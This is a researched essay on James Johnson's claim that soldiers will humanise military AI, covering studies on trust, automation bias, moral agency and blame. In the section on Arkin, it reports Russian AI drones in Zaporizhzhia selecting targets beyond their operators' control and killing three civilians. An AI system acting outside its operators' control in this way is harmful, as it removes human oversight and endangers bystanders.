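# James Johnson on Anthropomorphising AI in Military Human-Machine Interaction

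## Who James Johnson is and why he expects soldiers to humanise AI

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions, feelings or a mind, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars, storms and computers. James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, argues that soldiers and commanders will do it with the AI systems they work beside, and that this will change whom they trust, whom they blame and how they see the enemy. He makes the argument most fully in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, an article published in the journal *Global Society*, online in April 2023 and in the January 2024 print issue.

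Johnson is a senior lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, where he heads strategic studies. He also has a visiting post at Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies science and international security. He spent 20 years in finance before he became an academic, according to *OE in high places*, a profile by Queen Elizabeth's School, Barnet. Much of his research concerns nuclear deterrence and how leaders make decisions in a crisis. He advises the US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. His first book, on US-China military relations (2018), was followed by *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2021), *AI and the Bomb* (2023) and *The AI Commander* (2024). His forthcoming book, *Machines at the Brink*, deals with decision-support systems in nuclear crises. These systems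 analyse information and recommend options, which a person accepts or rejects. He returned to anthropomorphism in *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (2024), an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, and in a 2026 article in *International Affairs* on whether AI can behave ethically in military crises.

### The 2023 article

The title comes from the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that "we find faces in the moon, armies in the clouds". Johnson takes the line as an early description of a trait that psychologists now regard as deep-seated and common to all cultures. Some scholars suspect that this bias towards seeing living things evolved because mistaking a rock for a predator does a hunter little harm, while mistaking a predator for a rock can be fatal.

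Johnson asks why anthropomorphism is likely in military human-machine interaction, and what could follow. Human-machine interaction is the exchange between people and the machines they use or work beside, including the interface between them. He mostly has in mind hybrid teams, military units in which human soldiers and AI-controlled machines share tasks. His examples include bomb disposal, surveillance, logistics and the "Loyal Wingman" project, in which Boeing and the US Air Force are developing combat drones to fly in formation with crewed fighters.

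Johnson fears consequences for trust, responsibility and the treatment of enemies. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is at the task in hand. It is too high in automation bias, where people rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves, so they act on its wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. Johnson uses the term more loosely, for seeing an AI agent as more capable than it is. People can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting an automated system's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Questions of responsibility depend on who counts as a moral agent, a being that can make moral choices and bear responsibility for them. Johnson regards dehumanisation, which is seeing or treating people as less than human, as the inverse of anthropomorphism.

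Because few unclassified military studies exist, Johnson applied findings from civilian robotics and psychology to the armed forces. He ran no experiments of his own. He acknowledges the limits of this approach, calling much of his discussion "necessarily conceptual and speculative" and the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour and accidents "anecdotal". He thinks this evidence does not justify a ban on human-like design. He asks for studies of how common anthropomorphism is in military settings and whether it differs between groups of personnel.

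In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) divide research on military robots by how well civilian findings apply, which depends on the task. Some findings transfer with little change, because a drone that searches farmland for weeds or a disaster zone for survivors does much the same job as a surveillance drone. Findings transfer less well when a surgical robot moves from a civilian hospital to a military one under harsh conditions, where bandwidth drops, signals lag and staff work under stresses that the original designers never tested for. In war, injury, exhaustion and the death of a team leader also change how people behave, and the same information can lead to a different decision.

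Johnson's central claim is about tactical operations, so it mostly concerns questions on which Hepworth and colleagues think researchers need new knowledge. He could still be right, since combat stress might well strengthen a tendency that psychologists have found in calm volunteers. But civilian results cannot establish how strong the effect would be under fire, or even that it would run in the same direction.

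### Three reasons to see a mind in a machine

A universal tendency to humanise things cannot by itself explain why people treat one machine as a companion and another as an appliance. Johnson explains the difference with a theory that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. It has three factors, which can operate separately or together.

One factor, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo call elicited agent knowledge, is what people already know. Everyone learns about human beings from early childhood, and hardly anyone knows robots as well, so people reason about an unfamiliar agent from the human case. If a robot stops, for example, they may suppose it has seen something, because a person who stopped like that would have. They can correct this first guess once they understand the agent itself well enough.

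Another is the wish to explain and predict an agent's behaviour, called effectance motivation. People dealing with an agent want to know what it will do next, and they can use human motives as a ready-made hypothesis. The wish is stronger when the agent is hard to predict. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues later reported in *Making sense by making sentient* (2010) that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism.

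The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the need for company. People who lack human connection often compensate by treating non-human agents as if they were human.

Johnson applies the theory to combat by drawing on "Saving Private Robot" (2021), an article by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Eduardo Sandoval, three researchers at the University of New South Wales. The article examined how soldiers' tendency to anthropomorphise could help or harm hybrid teams. Following them, Johnson expects the tendency to be strongest where soldiers can see features that prompt comparison with a person, where survival depends on the team's cohesion, and where soldiers feel threatened or alone. He also considers machine-learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Users often cannot tell why such a system produced a particular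 output, so soldiers would have a strong incentive to understand it but little means of doing so. Johnson concludes that the tendency will probably be "especially acute".

Suppose an infantry squad patrols with an autonomous vehicle that carries its water and ammunition, and the vehicle halts on a track between two walls.

- Knowledge: the soldiers know how a human driver behaves when something about a road looks wrong, and this halt looks the same. They infer that the vehicle has noticed something.
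- Explanation: the vehicle gives no reason for stopping. It may have detected a wire, or dust may have confused a sensor. The soldiers have seconds to decide whether to take cover, and "it doesn't like that doorway" is an explanation they can act on.
- Company: the squad has been away from home for months and the vehicle has been on every patrol. Somebody has given it a name, and the soldier on night watch talks to it.

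Everyday driving offers some support for the knowledge step. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) point out in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, a companion paper to "Saving Private Robot", that drivers read one another's intentions from the way a car moves, even though they know the car itself has none. Cappuccio and his colleagues expect people to read self-driving vehicles in the same way, particularly those whose software has learned from recordings of human drivers.

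The explanation step is weaker than Johnson suggests. He argues from opacity, but Waytz and colleagues reported an effect of unpredictability, and a system can be opaque yet predictable. If the vehicle halts at every narrow gap, a squad that has seen this fifty times will expect the halt and need no motive to explain it, even though nobody can say what the software is computing. Johnson's inference therefore holds for machine learning that surprises its users, but is much weaker when they merely cannot explain it.

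The need for company also doesn't explain as well why a squad would humanise AI, since its members eat, sleep and patrol together and are seldom short of human contact. It applies better to an operator who works alone or a soldier cut off from the unit by fighting. Johnson's 2024 essay supports this explanation with research on chatbots during the pandemic, when people facing loneliness, anxiety or fear accepted more contact with the software and formed stronger emotional bonds with it. Soldiers at war also face fear, but they may not be isolated in the way those people were.

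Cappuccio and colleagues further limit the argument by distinguishing "hot" from "cold" scenarios. Hot scenarios are fast, dangerous and physical, so people rely on quick perceptual judgement. Cold ones, such as intelligence analysis or planning at a desk, leave time for detached scrutiny, and the researchers expect anthropomorphism to have little impact there. If they are right, the theory applies far better to soldiers on patrol than to the headquarters staff who appear in *The AI Commander* and in Johnson's 2026 article. However, they were writing in 2021, before conversational AI was widely used, and a system that answers a staff officer in fluent sentences also gives social cues.

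### Human-like design and its benefits

Johnson says developers also lead people to humanise AI by deliberately building human-like cues into their products. They do this to help users cope with too much information, to win acceptance and to encourage cooperation. The language used to describe AI has a similar effect. Researchers describe their systems with words such as "understand", "learn" and "intelligence", and popular culture and the news media go further and suggest emotion or consciousness. Johnson objects that this vocabulary hides how differently AI works from humans and gives people false ideas of what it can and cannot do.

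Design partly overlaps with the three factors. A face, a voice or a name works largely through the first, by making knowledge about humans easier to apply. But design is the cause an army can most easily change, since it can set requirements for an interface but not for human psychology.

Australia's armed forces, for example, tested software that advised units in complex operations through virtual human characters. Cappuccio and colleagues note that text and graphs would have been easier to build. The developers chose humanoid figures anyway, to make communication feel more natural.

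Johnson accepts that such choices can have benefits. Human-like cues can make soldiers readier to accept a machine, strengthen social bonds in a team under stress, and help people and machines adjust to each other during complex decisions. In the 2024 essay he cites findings that users judge human-like digital assistants to be more intelligent and credible than other kinds. The effect on trust may be small, however. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that participants trusted the most human-like virtual robot only modestly more than the least human-like one. Johnson also suggests that a force might train its drones to suppress human-like cues, or display false ones, to mislead an opponent.

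The case for coordination is the most developed. Cappuccio and colleagues argue that gesture, gaze and tone of voice need little training and leave a soldier's attention free for other work. They imagine human drivers escorting a convoy in formation with unmanned vehicles. The drivers might misjudge vehicles that moved purely mechanically, without the small hesitations and adjustments that signal what a driver is about to do. This is plausible, but the benefits of human-like design in combat are about as poorly documented as the dangers. The three researchers concede that the empirical evidence is sparse and rely instead on designers' practical know-how.

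A machine can be readable without acting like a human. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on teams of people and AI, stresses that robots should be understandable, predictable and easy to interpret as they work. A plain status light could meet that standard. Johnson also asks for predictable and well-communicated behaviour. This partly undercuts his forecast that soldiers will humanise AI, because the more predictable a machine is, the less reason they have to explain its behaviour by attributing a mind to it.

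### Soldiers and their robots

The best-known field evidence comes from Julie Carpenter's interviews with bomb-disposal personnel of the Iraq and Afghanistan era about the robots they worked with. One of them, Brady, told her that his team had named its TALON robot Elly and that he would talk to Elly and coax her along while at the controls. He laughed as he said it, and described the robots as "kind of part of the family, almost" (quoted in *Feeling with a robot*, 2023). Carpenter suggested that such attachment could lead soldiers to take risks for a machine, and she urged caution about giving bomb-disposal robots a more human shape.

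Cappuccio and colleagues also report that soldiers in both wars gave their robots names and genders and grieved for a destroyed one as they would for a teammate. One team sent a damaged robot away and asked the technicians to repair its parts rather than replace them, so that it would come back as the same individual. In at least one case, a soldier risked his life to save a robot from enemy fire.

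These stories show that soldiers can become attached to machines that look barely human or animal, so a human-like design is not necessary. They provide much less evidence about the mechanism Johnson proposes. Brady was steering Elly himself, so he knew why she moved and had no opaque algorithm to explain. He and his colleagues had long depended on the machine in dangerous work, and his word "family" suggests an addition to a close group more than a substitute for missing company. Naming a machine is also weak evidence that soldiers believe it has intentions, since sailors have named ships for centuries without believing that about them. Interviews of this kind can show that attachment happens and what it feels like, but not how common it is across an army.

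A simulation study with the US Air Force Academy comes closer to measuring behaviour. The University of South Australia (2019) reported that participants who worked with a personified robot were unwilling to sacrifice it. They took on more work and more personal risk, and stopped before putting the robot in danger. Teams that held their robots back achieved about as much overall as teams that used them, because the people worked harder to compensate. This suggests that personification alone can alter decisions. The danger was simulated, though, so the study does not show that people would accept the same risk under fire.

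Research from 2026 is more informative about reliance than about anthropomorphism. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reviews drone studies in which participants grew more comfortable relying on an autonomous drone over time. It also warns that people may become less able to notice and respond to failures as a machine's autonomy increases. Both findings matter for hybrid teams, but the participants may have grown more comfortable either because they came to see the drone as a colleague or simply because they learned that it was a good tool.

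### Does training remove the human model?

According to the knowledge factor in the 2007 theory, people fall back on what they know about humans until they have an adequate model of the thing in front of them. Johnson's summary leaves out the "until", and the omission favours his conclusion. Soldiers may build such a model because they train on a vehicle, maintain it and learn its faults, whereas a laboratory volunteer might meet a robot only once. If a squad knows that its vehicle stops whenever dust covers a particular sensor, it can consider that explanation when the vehicle stops between two walls, and should have less need to explain the stop in human terms. On this reasoning, civilian studies of first encounters would overstate how much experienced troops humanise their machines.

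Cappuccio and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that training would be enough. They distinguish explicit anthropomorphism, which people express in words and considered judgements, from implicit anthropomorphism, which appears in fast, habitual responses. An operator who would readily say that a robot is a mechanical device may still flinch when somebody damages it. Instruction mainly affects the explicit kind. The bomb-disposal teams fit this account because they were specialists who understood their robots and still became attached to them.

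With older equipment, training could teach soldiers which input produces which output. With a machine-learning system, they have to build a mental model from experience, by noticing regularities in what the machine does. That model can work well without treating the machine as human. But it depends on the conditions in which they formed it, so a software update or unfamiliar terrain can suddenly make it wrong. The machine would then surprise them again, and the theory predicts that people explain such surprises by human motives. A useful experiment would follow the same soldiers before and after training, and again after the system's behaviour changed, recording both how they described the machine and what they risked for it.

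## How human-like AI could lead to misplaced trust

Johnson argues that soldiers who see a machine as human-like take its speed and accuracy at one task as a sign of tactical competence, meaning good judgement in a fight. This leads them to trust it with more than it can do. They then put in less effort, leaving the machine to do work they should be sharing with it, which psychologists call social loafing. Johnson expects this to happen when human-machine teams look for targets, gather intelligence and assess what is happening around them.

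Among people, skill at a narrow task is often good evidence of wider skill. An analyst who can pick out an armoured vehicle in a blurred photograph within two seconds has probably studied such photographs for years, and will also know that a vehicle parked beside a clinic needs a second look. Software can have the first ability without the second, so anyone who judges it as they would a person will expect too much.

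Johnson acknowledges that researchers had not yet tested whether anthropomorphism explains such responses. In his 2024 essay, he adds a comparison with anti-lock brakes. Drivers who had them drove faster and closer to the car in front. This is a reasonable example of people relaxing when technology protects them, but it doesn't fit well with the first step of his argument, since nobody mistakes a braking system for a person. If complacency can arise without any human-likeness, researchers need experiments to measure how much human-likeness adds to it.

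### Two meanings of automation bias

Johnson uses "automation bias" loosely to mean a mistaken belief about what a machine can do. The term's standard meaning is a failure to check the machine's output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the standard meaning in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), as do researchers at the Australian National University in *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025).

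What officers believe about an AI system does not always determine how they use it. One officer may overrate a targeting system and still check every target because the rules require a second source. Another may know exactly how often the system fails but approve its output unread because forty targets are waiting and there are ten minutes to clear them. Correcting mistaken opinions would prevent few errors in the first case and none in the second. If the bias is a problem of perception, as Johnson defines it, making AI look less human is an obvious remedy. On the standard definition, which concerns behaviour, workload and time pressure may matter more, and even a plain text interface can produce the bias.

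Johnson describes automation bias inconsistently. In the conclusion of the 2023 article, he treats it as making people more likely to confuse speed with competence. In his 2026 article, *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, he lists automation bias, anthropomorphism and over-reliance as separate risks. The later list is easier to test, because researchers can measure how human a machine seems to people and then see whether those people rely on it more.

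### The drone-strike experiments

Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments in which people decided whether to kill after receiving random advice from a robot. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot agreed or disagreed, participants chose again, and then they fired a missile or withdrew.

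The robot disagreed in half the trials regardless of who was right. Participants did not know this and never learned whether an answer had been correct, though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with a life-size humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. The robot's physical presence did not affect how much they followed it. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

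For the second experiment the researchers recruited 423 American adults online and gave them one of three virtual machines.

| Version of the machine | Identifications reversed after it disagreed | Rated human-likeness (1 to 5) | Rated intelligence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked and gestured | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Non-humanoid that talked in the same way | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
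| Non-humanoid that gave its advice as text | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

The humanoid produced 2.8 percentage points more reversals than the text-only machine. The talking non-humanoid produced 3.8 points more, so adding a human shape to human-like speech did not increase reversals. Participants reversed only about 2% of their identifications when a machine agreed with them. When even the text-only machine disagreed, the rate was about 63 points higher, an increase more than twenty times the difference the humanoid design made. Holbrook and colleagues argue that small differences still deserve attention when lives are at stake, and 2.8 points would mean 28 extra reversals in every thousand disagreements. However, the humanoid's effect on the decision to fire or withdraw was only borderline statistically significant.

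Perceived intelligence mattered more consistently. In both experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions when it disagreed. In the second, participants also rated the machines as better at the task than themselves, at 3.78 against 2.85 out of 5. This supports the later step in Johnson's argument, from perceived competence to trust. But the humanoid did not score significantly higher for intelligence than the other two machines, so the experiment does not support the earlier step, from human-likeness to perceived competence. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have deferred to the robot first and then judged it intelligent to make sense of what they had done.

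The second experiment may understate the effect of human-like design, because the three machines did not seem very different to participants. Even the text-only version introduced the task aloud in a human voice. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest that people humanise machines by reflex and need mental effort to stop themselves, so a demanding task could lead them to humanise all three. That would support Johnson's argument, though the average rating for human-likeness was below the midpoint of the scale for every version. Human-like features might also matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, than in sorting images.

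"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for what the participants did. They were unsure of their own answers, with average confidence around 55%, and could not check them because the photograph's symbol was no longer visible. They also could not easily tell that the robot was guessing at random. It disagreed with them in six of the twelve trials, and an honest adviser as accurate as the students in the first experiment, making independent mistakes, would have disagreed in about five. The experiments do show how readily an unsure person yields to a confident machine. But they had no human adviser for comparison and no condition in which people got a second look without advice, so some of the reversals may have had little to do with machines.

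None of the participants were selected for military experience, and the researchers say the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real targeting procedures. No one seems to have directly replicated the study yet, although its second experiment reproduced the main result of the first in an older and more varied group.

### West Point cadets and the public

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random. The researchers told them the advice came from either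 an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still being tested.

The main comparison uses the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Among just the rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were roughly 60% lower.

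Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested a source was. Across all rounds with advice, cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time for a well-tested source and 4.6% for one still under test, while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' behaviour is closer to calibrated trust than anything Holbrook and colleagues observed, which is unsurprising because Holbrook's participants had no information about the robot's record.

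The difference between 18% here and 67% in the second drone experiment is probably due in large part to whether participants could check the advice. A participant who can look again at the wing tips has a reason to resist bad advice, while one trying to remember a symbol that has vanished has very little basis for doing so. For military use, this suggests asking what evidence an operator can still see when the recommendation arrives.

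The West Point result weakens the assumption that findings about the public carry over to soldiers. It doesn't refute Johnson, because nothing in the task looked or sounded human. It is less certain how much military education explains the gap between cadets and the public. The cadets took the survey three years later, after a large rise in everyday use of AI, and they were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but cannot account for every difference between American officer cadets and students in nine countries. Both groups also took the survey without the pressure of combat.

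### Rejecting advice that is right

Johnson's argument covers only excessive trust. Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, where people trust a system too little. Their example of the harm this can do is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. If human-like cues make people more willing to accept a machine's advice, they could help a crew in that position, though they could also harm a crew whose system is wrong.

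In the experiment, Kahn and colleagues recorded algorithm aversion in 45.1% of the public's rounds and 44.4% of the cadets'. They conclude that people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

These percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. This would mean that when the advice was correct, people failed to switch to it about nine times in ten, which is too high to plausibly reflect distrust alone. The count probably includes many people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The similarity between the two groups is therefore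 weak evidence about aversion.

### Trusting machines for being unlike people

People might overtrust machines because machines are unlike humans, which is the opposite of the reason Johnson gives. A commander could trust a targeting system because, unlike a lieutenant, it does not get tired or lose its nerve, and it may seem to have no stake in the outcome.

Some of the evidence fits this better than it fits Johnson's account. In the survey by Kahn and colleagues, members of the public who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points, and cadets were also less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. Within the groups, though, people's general attitude to AI did not predict whether they would follow its advice.

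Bailey (2025), in *Human or machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, varied both how human-like an AI teammate was and how reliable it was. Participants had 90 seconds to work out where a Google Earth image came from, with suggestions from the AI and a human teammate, who usually disagreed. They then rated which had influenced them more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The reliable AI with fewer human-like traits had the most influence, scoring 77, compared with 69 for the reliable AI with more of them. Bailey concludes that human-like traits protect trust when an AI is unreliable, but the difference between the two unreliable AIs (65 against 62) was not statistically significant. The experiment was small, and its firmest result is that people said they trusted the reliable AI more.

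Other experiments support Johnson. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, cites work by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. It also cites a robot study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. However, the trust people report does not always match how they act. *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by Cohen, Demir and colleagues, describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more human-like game adviser but did not act on its advice any differently.

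Human-likeness may matter most after a machine has made a mistake, though the findings conflict. Cohen and colleagues cite research led by Ewart de Visser in which people at first trusted less human-like agents more, but lost less trust in human-like ones when they failed. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, a later study that de Visser worked on, suggests the opposite. In it, 50 men talked with a humanoid robot that either gestured and nodded or stayed still. After two sessions without errors, the robot began to interrupt them and give illogical reasons. The robot's influence over their decisions fell by more than half. Stated trust dropped for both versions, but the loss of trust carried through to what people did only with the expressive robot.

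On that evidence, a human-like manner might help soldiers abandon a failing machine sooner. But the robot failed by being rude and irrelevant, which anyone would notice, whereas a targeting system can be wrong while appearing to work normally. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues published the research in *Science Robotics* as *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Two of the team, Ayaz and de Visser (2026), point out that all the participants were young men and that the study used only one robot design.

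Neither explanation accounts for much of the behaviour in the two target-identification studies. The text-only machine persuaded slightly fewer people than the humanoid, the opposite of what we would expect if seeming unlike a human were the main cause of overtrust. Kahn and colleagues' participants also changed their answers nearly as often for a human analyst as for an AI (11.1% against 12.1% among the public, and 6.1% against 6.5% among cadets). Participants' uncertainty looks more important. In the first drone experiment, people who deferred to the robot had an average initial confidence of 49%, compared with 66% for those who did not.

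Johnson's account and the rival explanation also overlap, since speed and accuracy are among the things people admire in machines. They differ over what else people expect of the machine. A soldier who takes it for a kind of colleague might expect it to notice a surrender, while one who sees it as a fast, accurate instrument has no reason to. Researchers could test this by asking people what else they think the system can do, as well as how often they follow it.

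### When the machine is usually right

In the 2023 article, Johnson describes AI as "brittle, inefficient, vulnerable, and myopic". He submitted the article in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and his description no longer fits AI in general. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army unit using the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets, needed twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand. It may be sensible to rely on better systems more than would have been justified with those of 2022.

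The word "brittle" has lasted better as a description of AI in conditions it was not trained for. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident wrong answers in another, and that operators cannot consistently catch these errors in time.

Better performance can make misplaced trust harder to avoid. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked hundreds of outputs and found nothing wrong has little incentive to check the next one. Any remaining errors may also look plausible.

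Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 identifications and is 90% accurate. A wary operator who catches 80 of its 100 errors lets 20 through. The system is then improved to 99% accuracy, and its operator relaxes and catches only 3 of the 10 errors. Seven get through, so the team is safer even though the human is doing a worse job. Now the unit moves to unfamiliar terrain and accuracy drops to 80%. If the relaxed operator still catches 30% of errors, 140 of the 200 get through, whereas an operator catching 80% would let through 40. A good average record can therefore hide a serious weakness. This can happen even if the machine doesn't seem human.

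### Deceiving an enemy with human-like cues

An opponent could also exploit misplaced trust. Johnson thinks drones that hide or fake human-like cues could serve in false-flag operations, which disguise who is responsible for an attack, and might eventually learn such tricks by themselves. In 2024 he described this as a possible source of "significant and novel tactical advantages", especially where one side has much better information than the other. At close quarters, soldiers can read an opponent's intentions from gestures and expressions. A drone hides these, so soldiers have to rely on whatever cues it gives. For instance, a drone that slowed and circled like a hesitant pilot might lead an air-defence crew to wait.

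The idea is plausible but speculative. The small effect of human-like design in the drone-strike experiments doesn't show whether it is right, because accepting a partner's advice is a different task from predicting an enemy's next move. Enemies also have more direct ways to exploit an army's reliance on AI. ARI lists corrupted training data, inputs designed to fool the software, and electronic warfare. An enemy who can make a targeting system misidentify a truck benefits whenever the crew accepts the result unchecked, whether or not the system seems human.

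## Responsibility, moral standing and the dehumanised enemy

Johnson worries that soldiers who rely on machines to find targets will also give up part of the decision to fire. He argues that calling a machine "ethical" or "responsible" implies that it can reason about right and wrong and feel compassion or mercy. Soldiers could then treat it as a moral authority instead of a tool. He adds that seeing a machine as conscious implies that it deserves empathy, protection and even freedom.

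Johnson discusses all this as moral agency, but deserving protection differs from bearing responsibility. A baby, for example, deserves protection but cannot be responsible for anything. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) uses a helpful distinction from psychology between agency (the ability to think, plan and act on purpose) and experience (the ability to feel). A soldier might feel sorry for a damaged robot without trusting its judgement about whom to shoot.

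### Ethical machines and ethical use

In his 2024 essay, Johnson says people easily confuse functional ethics, where the machine itself behaves ethically, with operational ethics, where people use the machine ethically. Suppose a sentry robot holds its fire when an intruder drops his rifle. The functional description is that the robot spared him, while the operational one is that engineers wrote and tested a rule about dropped weapons and a commander judged it good enough for this post. The difference matters most when the rule fails and the robot shoots someone who is surrendering, because the operational description includes people who must answer for the shooting.

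Johnson cites a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The Board warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement and ensuring operational morality". It used "operational morality" to mean the professional ethics of the people who design, deploy and handle robots. The Board gave this warning even though it thought the Pentagon was underusing autonomous systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012). It also complained that the debate about robot ethics made people distrust unmanned systems.

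In HuffPost, Heather Roff accused the Pentagon of avoiding questions of morality and responsibility. She noted that it did not seem to endorse "ethical governors", rules in a weapon's software that would, for example, stop it from targeting a civilian. But Johnson's distinction does not exclude such rules. An engineer can make the operational choice to program a weapon not to fire near a hospital without believing that the weapon cares about the patients.

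### Arkin's case for lawful robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Johnson presents Arkin's work as an example of what happens when people apply human moral language to machines.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin attributes soldiers' war crimes to revenge, frustration, contempt for the enemy, poor training and unclear orders. A robot, he argues, would feel no fear or anger. It would not need to protect itself, so it could wait until it was sure of a target, even if waiting risked its destruction. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person. It also need not force new information to fit its expectations, an error Arkin links to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. In a team of soldiers and robots, a robot could record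 violations by anyone, and its presence might deter some of them. If such robots broke the law less often than soldiers and did the job as well, fewer civilians would die, and Arkin thinks there might then be a moral duty to use them.

This argument does not depend on anthropomorphism. Arkin says that these systems have no moral agency, that engineers need not reproduce the full moral faculties of humans, and that a human must always bear responsibility. He uses "autonomy" to mean only that a machine can choose and attack a target without further human intervention once it has its task. He compares results, and draws a parallel with precision-guided bombs, which people can prefer to unguided ones without thinking them merciful. Human Rights Watch has called the use of guided bombs in cities a moral imperative.

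Johnson's criticism applies better to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin writes that robots could outperform humans in "moral behavior" and treat people "more humanely" than people treat each other. A commander who heard only those phrases might well think that such a robot has a conscience.

The main uncertainty is whether anyone can build such a machine. By 2013 Arkin had tested a prototype in simulation, but he said profound problems remained, including telling targets apart and recognising people who were out of the fight. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He later proposed limiting these weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and to intense wars between states.

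A July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, shows why a weapon's lack of emotion is not enough to protect civilians. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) describes Russian drones that used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station, beyond their operators' control. One miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Arkin could reply that the law already forbids using weapons that have not been shown to distinguish civilians adequately.

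Others object to autonomous targeting even if it works. The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the case for it in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still finds it unethical, for reasons that do not depend on how many people it kills. Like Arkin's case, his objection applies whether or not soldiers humanise the weapon.

### Do people accept machines as moral agents?

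Johnson's fear that machines will gain moral authority can come true only if people accept a machine as a moral decision-maker. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) provides some early evidence on this. The researchers gave 720 online participants a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which commanders had approved a missile strike that would stop a suicide bombing but might kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launched or cancelled the strike, and participants judged the decision and explained their answers.

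In their explanations, 29% of those who read about an AI denied that it could be a moral agent, for instance by writing that someone had merely programmed it. Among those who read about a drone, 51% did. This gives Johnson some support, since the label alone seems to affect how readily people apply moral standards. But the story presented the machine as making the decision, so some participants who didn't deny its moral agency may simply have accepted that premise. Judging a machine's decision is also different from deferring to its conscience.

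*Beyond the Machine* (2026), a review of research on anthropomorphism in AI, argues that a human-like voice, face or style of language can lead people to infer moral agency. This research does not test Johnson's claim about words such as "ethical". Researchers could test it by giving soldiers the same targeting software under the names "ethical targeting system" and "rule-based targeting system", then measuring whether they questioned its recommendations less often under the first name.

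Anthropomorphic terms could also do harm even where everyone knows that software has no conscience. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that responsibility is a relation between people, who can answer to one another. Schwarz fears that the label "responsible AI" draws attention to design and legal compliance and away from wider moral questions about war.

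### Who gets the blame?

In 2023 Johnson wrote that people feel less responsible for a task when they use a human-like machine, and make it a scapegoat when it malfunctions. He repeated this in 2024, but added that a machine's human-like behaviour in combat may lead people to hold its designers and operators more responsible. Both could happen at once if, for example, a crew blamed its software for an error and the public held the crew responsible.

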